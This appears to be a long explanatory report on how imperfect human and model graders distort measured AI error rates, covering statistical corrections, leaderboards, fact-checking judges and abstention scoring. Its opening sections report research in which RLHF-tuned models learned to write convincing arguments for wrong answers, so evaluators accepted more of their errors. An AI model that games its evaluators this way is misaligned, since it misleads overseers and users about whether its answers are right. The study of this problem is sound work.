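The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. At 250 words a minute, reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes.

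In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues tuned both models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on demonstrations and then trained them with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This simulated reward predicted a student's verdict almost as well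 as another student's verdict did (correlation of 0.59 versus 0.63).

For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the versions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The false approval rate in the last column is the share of wrong answers they accepted, which equals one minus the detection rate.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False approval rate |
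|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that both versions got wrong. Each comparison had about 100 such questions, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points if the verdicts are independent. All three rises are larger than that. Lack of effort doesn't explain them, since evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions' arguments and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

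Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had evaluators judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the earlier increase. In the reading task, though, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and answered that they were unsure, which counted as not approving.

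### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that in the reading task, the language model received only the opening of the passage and neither reward model received any of it. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to argue persuasively.

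They then repeated the training with the general reward, gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made some difference.

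Wen et al.'s first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier study had lacked it too. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, but they didn't rerun that task or the task-specific reward, or repeat the human evaluation.

The criticism seems right to me about ordinary RLHF, in that Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much a well-run training process would mislead people. But the evaluators did accept many more of the tuned models' errors, whatever led those models to write as they did. The same people, making the same effort, caught 59% of one model's errors and 35% of another's, so an evaluator can't assume that a detection rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

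### Correcting the observed error rate

If we know how often graders detect errors and how often they raise false alarms, we can work back from their verdicts to the true error rate. Let e be the true error rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Graders mark a share D of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, so

observed rate = e · D + (1 − e) · F

Solving for e gives

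e = (observed rate − F) / (D − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent formula for accuracy.

In this hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 400 of which are wrong both before and after RLHF, and graders mark 20% of the right answers as wrong. The share of wrong answers they catch falls from 59% to 34.9%, as Wen and colleagues measured with the task-specific reward. Before RLHF, graders mark 236 wrong answers and 120 right ones as wrong. Afterwards, they mark about 140 wrong answers and the same 120 right ones as wrong.

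| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Observed error rate | 35.6% | 26.0% |
| Corrected with the old detection rate | 40% | 15% |
| Corrected with the new detection rate | 40% | 40% |

The raw verdicts show an improvement of nearly 10 points when there is none. Correcting both results with the old detection rate increases this spurious improvement to 25 points.

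The 20% false alarm rate is an assumption, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators probably did much worse. If about half of the tuned model's answers to the reading questions were wrong, evaluators with a false approval rate of 65.1% and an overall error rate of 58.5% would have rejected about 52% of the right answers and only about 35% of the wrong ones. The formula assumes that D is greater than F, so it would not work for verdicts like these.

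Raw verdicts can also overstate the error rate. They are accurate only when the true rate equals F / (F + 1 − D), which is 33% before RLHF in the example and 24% after. For a model that errs only 10% of the time, graders with the original detection rate would report 23.9%, and three-quarters of the answers they marked wrong would be correct. False alarms therefore matter more as models improve, and an evaluator who measures only detection will miss the larger source of error.

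### Reusing rates from another model

Measuring D and F takes expert labels, and the measurements can be reliably reused only if the graders' chance of marking an answer depends only on whether it is wrong. Lee and colleagues show that under this condition the correction stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, that chance also depended on which version of the model had written the answer.

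Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators reuse the rates anyway. The graders were language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen according to the key. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, and 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49) after Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared rates.

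The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, D − F, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Because the formula divides by this difference, any mismatch in the rates distorts the estimate more when the grader is weaker. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

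Fiedler recommends checking whether D − F differs between the models before sharing rates. The check can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't guarantee that sharing rates is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in D − F was small enough to be chance, yet the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

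### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Even with rates measured on the right model, the correction can be very imprecise. Lee and colleagues give its variance, which in the notation used here is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + e² · D(1 − D)/m₁ + (1 − e)² · F(1 − F)/m₀] / (D − F)²

Here p is the observed rate among n answers that have only the graders' verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the expert audit.

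Suppose experts audit 200 of the tuned model's answers and find 80 wrong. The detection rate D, 34.9%, then has a standard error of 5.3 points. The correction multiplies any error in D by e / (D − F), or 0.4 / 0.149, so D contributes a standard error of about 14 points to the corrected rate. The false alarm rate F, measured on the other 120 answers, contributes about 15 points. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard error is 20.5 points, even with an unlimited number of annotators' verdicts.

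But the experts found that 80 of the 200 audited answers were wrong, which gives a direct estimate of 40% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the audit to correct the graders' verdicts instead makes the estimate about six times less precise. The audit would need about 7,000 answers for the corrected rate to be as precise as a count of errors in the original 200.

Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty by choosing how many right and wrong answers to audit. In this example, the best split is about 89 wrong answers and 111 right ones, which lowers the standard error from 20.5 points to 20.4.

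An imprecise correction can also produce impossible results, such as a negative error rate. If the audit puts the false alarm rate at 27% instead of 20%, the observed rate of 26% is corrected to about −13%. Negative rates also appeared in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether models recommend products and films that exist in a catalogue. One of the grader's rates for the film catalogue was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

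### Combining cheap and expert labels

The graders' verdicts can still add something to the audit if the evaluator uses them to adjust its result. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In the version set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate can be written as

estimate = a + λ · (g_rest − g_audit)

Here a is the error rate that experts found in the audit, g_audit is the share of the audited answers that graders marked, and g_rest is the share they marked among the remaining answers. If the graders marked 30% of the audited answers but only 26% of the rest, the audited answers probably had a slightly higher error rate than the rest. With λ = 0.19, the estimate falls from 40% to 39.2%.

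The number λ sets how far the graders can move the estimate. If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the graders are biased, because their errors affect g_rest and g_audit equally. A variant called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. According to Fiedler, the best value for yes-or-no verdicts is

λ = e(1 − e)(D − F) / [p(1 − p)]

As D − F approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the audit alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead applies a larger multiplier to the grader's verdicts as the grader gets weaker.

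The next table compares standard errors for an audit of 200 answers, 40% of them wrong, assuming an unlimited number of cheap verdicts. The last row is for a hypothetical careful grader.

| Grader | D | F | Correlation with expert labels | Audit alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RLHF | 34.9% | 20% | 0.17 | 3.5 points | 20.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Before RLHF | 59% | 20% | 0.40 | 3.5 points | 8.0 points | 3.2 points |
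| Careful | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |

The correlation ρ between the graders' verdicts and the expert labels determines how much the verdicts help. PPI++ multiplies the audit's standard error by √(1 − ρ²). The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a smaller standard error than the audit only if ρ exceeds about 0.71. With the graders in the first row, any number of verdicts helps only as much as about 6 extra expert labels, while with the careful grader it helps as much as more than 500.

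Paying for the cheap verdicts is therefore sensible only if the graders are fairly good. With a very small audit, using the verdicts can make the estimate less accurate, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few expert labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more accurate than the expert labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. The threshold is 0.07 for an audit of 200 and 0.19 for an audit of 30. Right-or-wrong labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that an evaluator with 30 expert labels and the graders in the first row should ignore the graders.

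Evaluators can also use the correlation to plan an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives how many expert labels such a study needs. If the cheap labels are uninformative, it needs as many as it would without them. In this example, an audit alone needs 600 expert labels to reduce the standard error to 2 points. PPI++ lowers that to about 583 with the graders after RLHF, about 505 with the graders before RLHF, and about 163 with the careful grader.

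Comparing two versions takes more labels than estimating one rate. If experts audit 200 answers from each version, the estimated difference in error rates has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35%, they would need to audit about 1,470 answers from each. Auditing both versions' answers to the same questions usually reduces this number, because some of the variation in question difficulty cancels out.

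The audited answers must also be a random sample of the answers that the estimate describes. If the evaluator sends experts the answers that looked suspicious, the error rate in the audit will be too high, and prediction-powered inference won't correct the bias. Each new version of the model requires a new labeled sample.

Sometimes that is impossible. For example, a developer may want the error rate in private conversations that a grading program can process but experts aren't allowed to read. The Rogan-Gladen correction can then use the graders' error rates on similar public prompts, provided that the graders are good and their error rates are the same on the private conversations. The developer can't check whether those rates are the same, so it should state the result with less confidence.

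Ignoring the graders' errors altogether is still worse. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports, the 95% interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. But prediction-powered intervals can miss it too. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with Mistral Large as the grader, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below that interval.

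### Win rates

Evaluators often ask graders which of two models gave the better answer instead of asking whether each answer is right. Fiedler points out that the same formula applies to the resulting win rate. D becomes the chance that graders choose model A when A's answer is better, and F the chance that they choose A when model B's answer is better.

If graders make mistakes equally often in both directions, they understate the difference between the models. For example, if model A's answer is better in 60% of pairs and graders pick the better answer 70% of the time, A still wins, but its observed win rate is only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

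Annotators' preference for one model's manner can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose model A answers confidently, model B hedges, and A's answer is better in 40% of pairs. If annotators choose A in 80% of the pairs where it is better and 50% of the pairs where it is worse, A wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62% of the comparisons.

Knowing the graders' overall accuracy doesn't fix this. These graders pick the better answer in 62% of pairs. If an evaluator assumes they are equally accurate in both directions, and so sets D to 62% and F to 38%, the corrected estimate is that A is better in 100% of pairs. Using the separate rates of 80% for D and 50% for F gives the correct estimate of 40%.

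To measure those rates, experts need to judge which answer is better in a sample of the pairs. They can do this when one answer is true and the other false. When the models differ only in how cautious they are, it is better to treat the win rate only as a measure of what the graders preferred.

### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena) ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Wen and colleagues point out that these voters are untrained and often spend only about a minute on the task. The operator has no reference labels, so it has no detection or false alarm rates with which to correct the votes, however many people vote.

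Arena does adjust for style. It adds terms for features such as an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · (x_A − x_B))

Here s is a model's score, x measures a feature such as length, and γ is that feature's estimated effect on votes. Suppose model A always writes longer answers than model B and beats it 60% of the time, a lead of 0.405 on the logistic scale. If the difference in length adds 0.3 to that lead, A's adjusted lead is 0.105, and its adjusted win rate is about 53%.

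Like Ferrara and colleagues' method for training on biased comparisons, the adjustment covers only measured features. It may also penalise longer answers that won because of their useful details.

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that placed it second on the LMArena leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters. It doesn't show whether the experimental version made more false statements, because a vote doesn't record whether either answer was true.

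A leaderboard could measure how often voters choose a false answer over a true one by having experts check a random sample of the answers in its factual contests. It could then publish this rate separately for each model. Prediction-powered methods can combine the experts' labels with the votes, but most assume that the evaluator chose the pairs without looking at earlier results, whereas a leaderboard may use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for ranking models under those conditions.

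### Annotators who produced no training data

When Ouyang and colleagues brought in annotators who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data, these people preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. What we can learn from this depends on what each possible explanation would have predicted. With invented preference rates:

| Why the original annotators prefer the tuned model | Original annotators | New annotators |
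|---|---|---|
| Its answers are better | 70% | 70% |
| People in general trust its tone | 70% | 70% |
| It has learned the original team's peculiar tastes | 70% | 50% |

A result near 70% from the new annotators counts against the last explanation. It doesn't distinguish between the first two, since both predict it equally well.

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were new annotators in this sense. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people in an earlier study, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. Yet training a language model against either reward made a separate group of freelancers accept more of its wrong answers. A weakness in one group's judgements evidently can carry over to people who contributed nothing to the reward.

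To tell a real improvement from a shared bias, Ouyang and colleagues would have needed a second group that differed from the first in its ability to check claims. They could have given some of the same answers to fact-checkers with sources and no time limit, then compared both groups of annotators' verdicts with the fact-checkers' labels. If the annotators had preferred InstructGPT just as strongly when the fact-checkers found its answer false and GPT-3's true, they would have been responding to something other than accuracy.

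## Grading facts with experts, fact-checking software and model judges

Evaluators who doubt their annotators' factual judgments have four main alternatives. They can pay experts to look things up, compare short answers with a key, run software that checks each claim against published sources, or use a language model as a judge. Software and model judges are much cheaper than experts, but they can still reproduce annotators' errors because they rely on sources people wrote and were shaped by preferences people expressed.

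Careful human checking is slow. When Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) validated their benchmark in *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students extracted and checked a little over 120 claims from ten model answers about research papers. This took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim, because the students had to understand each paper before they could tell whether it supported the claim. Fan and colleagues wanted up to 1,500 verdicts per model in each of three subject areas, which at that pace would have taken up to 125 hours per model in each area. They used software instead. The searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the fees for the judge model, GPT-5-mini.

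| Method | Cost | What it can cover | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with time and sources | Minutes of skilled work per claim | Almost any claim, but few of them | Disagreement over whether a source supports a detail; topics outside their field |
| Fixed reference answers | High once, then almost nothing | Short questions with one right answer | Wrong, ambiguous or outdated answers in the key |
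| Claim-by-claim checking by software | Search and model fees for each claim | Long answers about published material | Claims stripped of context, sources not found |
| Model judge without evidence | One model call per answer | Any text | The judge's own false beliefs and its taste in style |

Evaluators often combine these methods. Grading is much easier for a model judge that compares an answer with a key than for one that relies on its own knowledge, so a report that says only "graded by a language model" omits the most important detail, which is whether the judge had a key.

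### Checking one answer claim by claim

HalluHard requires models to cite a source for their factual claims, so the checking software can look up that source. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen. The model replies that ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding, that it is best avoided without medical advice, and that a national guideline recommends a clotting test within seven days of starting it. The model cites the guideline (invented for this example) for the last two points.

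A language model first splits the answer into claims. HalluHard's extractor keeps only claims that come with a reference, so the uncited statement about bleeding may never reach the checker. That statement is true, but the checker would miss an uncited falsehood in the same way. The second claim depends on the patient's question. If the extractor drops the words "for people taking warfarin", the checker receives the claim that ibuprofen is best avoided without medical advice, which is too strong for most healthy adults. The checker would also miss the omission if an answer didn't mention bleeding, because there would be no false claim to extract.

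Fan and colleagues do not check claims separately in programming tasks because too much context is lost. A model may define a function in one part of its answer and call it in another. Someone who searches the web for the function's name alone finds nothing and concludes that the model invented it. Their judge therefore reads the whole answer and marks it as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

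For the other claims, the software looks for evidence. A planner writes a search query, collects five candidate sources and decides whether they are enough. If not, it searches again, up to five times, typically opening up to two web pages and one PDF each time. It then splits the text into blocks and keeps the roughly 1,500 words that most resemble the claim. If the seven-day rule is in a table or footnote that doesn't resemble the claim much, it won't reach the judge. The search may also find an older edition of the guideline with a different interval.

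An earlier tool, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), reads only search result snippets. It can mark a true claim as unsupported because the relevant passage is further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Opening the full page helps, but the software can't always do so. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini models with web search because their judge couldn't open the links the models returned.

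Finally, the judge checks whether the cited source exists as described and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Suppose the guideline recommends a test within seven days for patients over 65 and within fourteen for everyone else. The model's claim would then be right for only some patients, and careful judges could disagree about whether omitting the age condition makes it unsupported. A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so HalluHard's rate measures unsupported claims rather than false ones.

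These failures compound. If the extractor keeps 90% of claims intact, the search finds the right passage for 85% of those, and the judge correctly grades 95% of the claims that remain, only about 73% of the original claims receive a sound verdict.

### How closely the checkers agree with people

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen models as judges of short answers to trivia questions, a task on which people nearly always agree. Only the largest judges came reasonably close to the human verdicts, and even their overall score for a model could be off by 5 points. The judges also tended to be lenient. These judges are now obsolete, but a 5-point error would still reorder many leaderboards.

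Fan and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026, using the claims the two students had checked. The table compares each tool's output with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
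| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the tools are good at telling whether a source exists. They are worse at telling whether it supports the claim, which is where most errors occur. HalluHard's judge has the highest agreement on support, 87.9%, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. With only about 120 claims, that figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the judge's lead over SAFE could be due to chance.

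The percentages also make the agreement look better than it is, because most models' claims in this subject area failed the support check. If three-quarters of the students' sample failed, a program that rejected every claim without reading it would agree with them 75% of the time. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.68 for HalluHard's judge and 0.51 for SAFE, compared with 0.80 between the students. An agreement rate also doesn't show how many disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms, which an evaluator needs to know to correct the observed error rate.

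### When the reference answer is wrong

Using an answer key avoids most of these problems because the right answers are set in advance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and revises them, and people then review them.

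One draft question asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so a model could give a correct answer that did not match the answer key and be marked wrong. The agent changed the question to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted another question, about the output of a copper mine at a given price, because it could not remove the ambiguity.

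Answer keys also go out of date. If a key is based on a 2022 guideline and the recommended interval for a blood test has since changed, a model that gives the new interval is marked wrong. And if the people who write the key share a misconception, every model's answers are graded against it.

Making a benchmark harder can concentrate errors in its answer key. To keep their questions difficult, Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many laboratories and used the results to choose the final set. But a question with a wrong key also looks difficult, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the developer keeps only the questions that most models fail. If 10% of the sound questions and all the faulty ones remain, the final set has 970 sound questions and 300 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 3%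 to 24%. Human review should catch some of the faulty questions. To find the rest, an evaluator should start with questions where every strong model gives the same answer and is marked wrong.

SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions, has an estimated error rate of 3%, which matters once models do well. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on it. A model that knew everything would score about 97%, so the remaining differences between top models may come largely from errors in the answer key. Artificial Analysis has since revised its own benchmark, AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 corrects questions that were ambiguous or contained errors and removes those that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

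A grader still has to decide whether a model's answer matches the key. One of the AA-Omniscience questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key gives 24.8 million Btu per ton. An answer of 28.0 is wrong, and 25 counts as partly correct. This kind of grading takes little expertise, so human grades are a reasonable standard for judging a model grader. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model to grade answers because it agreed with manual grading more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5.

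### How annotators' bias returns through a judge

Most models that serve as judges have gone through instruction tuning and preference training, so they can inherit the annotators' preferences. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer more often than people did. A judge that is given sources is less prone to this kind of bias, but a confident tone may still sway it in borderline cases.

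Annotators' errors can also affect model judges through validation, though this route is less obvious. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with human labels, so if the annotators miss errors, developers may choose a judge that misses the same ones. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. A hurried panel marks 80 of the false claims and none of the true ones. Judge X marks 180 of the false claims, including all 80 that the panel found, plus 16 true ones. Judge Y marks 70 of the panel's 80 and nothing else.

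| | False claims caught | True claims marked | Agreement with the panel | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 90% | 2% | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| Judge Y | 35% | 0% | 99.0% | 87.0% |

A developer who relies on agreement with the panel will choose Y, which misses nearly two-thirds of the errors.

When the model judge and the human graders disagree, the remedy is to find out which was right. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) describes such a check. A grading model with web access extracted claims from answers and assessed them. People then assessed the same claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and took this as grounds for trusting it.

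That is more informative than the 75% alone, which might have looked like a reason to reject the grader. But inspecting only the disagreements won't reveal errors that both sides missed. In the example above, judge X and the panel passed the same 20 false claims. An inspector who looked only at their disagreements would put X's detection rate at 100% (180 of 180 errors), when the true rate is 90% (180 of 200). The inspector should therefore also check a random sample of the claims on which the grader and the people agreed, without knowing which verdict came from which side.

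In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience, and also began using Luna to grade two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement, but the announcement gives no agreement figure. It reports that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. Since the index combines several tests, a small change in it could hide a larger one in AA-Omniscience.

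### What published human evaluations leave out

Researchers need human labels to validate model judges, but their papers often say too little about how they obtained those labels. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published from 2019 to 2024 in major language processing conferences and journals, and checked each for ten pieces of information.

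| Information | Evaluations that lack it, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| How the researchers ensured annotation quality | 41 |
| What they paid the annotators | 37 |
| The annotation interface | 34 |
| Agreement between annotators | 20 or 27 |
| Skills required of annotators | 19 |
| Guidelines for annotators | 18 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
| A definition of hallucination | 5 |

The survey's text lists 27 evaluations with missing agreement figures, but a chart shows 20. The chart's total may leave out evaluations that name a statistic without giving a result.

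Only eight of the evaluations supplied all ten pieces of information. Only six of those with guidelines gave annotators examples of what to look for. Details were missing more often at the two most prestigious conferences, although both have used a checklist since 2022 that asks for several of these details.

Of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and 2 low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers leave out low figures because reviewers hold them against a paper, and they urge reviewers not to reject carefully done work because of low agreement. If they are right about the omissions, the published figures may not be typical of the task.

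The definitions differ in what they compare an answer with. Most of the evaluations checked answers against a supplied text, as is normal for summaries. Only seven used outside knowledge, and for 11 the survey could not establish what the annotators had used. One definition included missing information that could lead to errors in a patient's treatment after discharge, which most other definitions would not count as hallucination. For the same answers, a study using that definition would report a higher rate than one that counts only false statements.

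The survey probably underrepresents papers that mention a human check only in passing, because the researchers ranked 731 papers by how often they used the relevant terms and read only the top 150. One researcher coded each paper and two then reviewed all the codes, but they did not measure how often they agreed. The counts are still large enough to show that missing details are common.

The share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation is falling. Judge models appeared in one hallucination paper in 2023 and in 40 in 2024, about 5% of that year's total. If researchers validate these judges against older human labels, the gaps in the older studies carry over to the judges.

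### Scoring a model that can say "I don't know"

Even with reliable verdicts, the evaluator has to decide how to score an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. The exception, WildBench, has a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, and the judge may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false statements. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, and these may accept a wrong guess.

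They propose giving each question a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the prompt. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.5 an error costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

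Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Scoring | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 25 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −35 |

Model A gives five more right answers than Model B and 30 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one-sixth of a point. At a penalty of one-sixth, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than about 14% sure, a threshold few people would accept for advice about medicines.

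These scores assume that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes. If the prompt states the threshold, a good model should answer less often as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can test for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the right and wrong answers at each. Model B's score of −35 at t = 0.9 would be a fair criticism of the model only if the prompt had stated that threshold.

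They want established benchmarks to adopt these rules, because a special test for hallucination has little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. A search tool doesn't remove the problem, because the leaderboards still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

### Objections to penalising errors

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because an error about warfarin matters more than one about a film title. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in each use, but they consider that impractical and argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if everyone can see it. This seems right for comparing models, but a hospital choosing between two models would need a threshold based on the harm that errors could do there.

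Penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97 out of 100 under plain scoring, but only 70 at t = 0.9, because it loses nine points on each faulty question. It could score higher by guessing which answers the key contains. High thresholds therefore require a much more accurate key than most benchmarks have.

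Answers don't always fit into three classes. A grader has to call a false answer that carries a warning either wrong or an abstention, and the two verdicts differ by three points at t = 0.75. Long answers are even harder to grade because, in the theory behind the proposal, one false statement makes the whole answer an error. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one would lose three points, while a refusal would lose nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that degrees of error would suit long answers better.

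A model could also learn to follow a threshold on tests that state one but keep guessing when users don't give one. Developers could put a threshold in their products' standing instructions, but they would first have to check that the model follows it in ordinary conversation, where nobody scores the answers.

The claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations to persist is also less certain than the arithmetic behind it. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but this doesn't show how strongly developers train their models for such scores. Jha and colleagues come closer to testing the claim in their experiment with medical exam questions, where changing the reward for abstaining greatly changed how often their model guessed. But they changed the training reward itself, and nobody has measured how much of that effect a published benchmark can produce.

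None of this justifies continuing to score abstentions as errors. If a report counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, readers can apply any penalty they like. But they would still need a run with a stated threshold to learn how the model behaves under it.

### Current results and what they count

AA-Omniscience puts part of this proposal into practice. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and the main score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the same as setting t at 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, but even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

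The latest scores are much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. The models have no search tool, so the test measures what they can recall and whether they can detect gaps in their knowledge. Across 86 models, scores were almost the same on the published and private questions, so there is little sign that the models had memorised the published answers.

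The same page reports a hallucination rate, defined as the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstentions)

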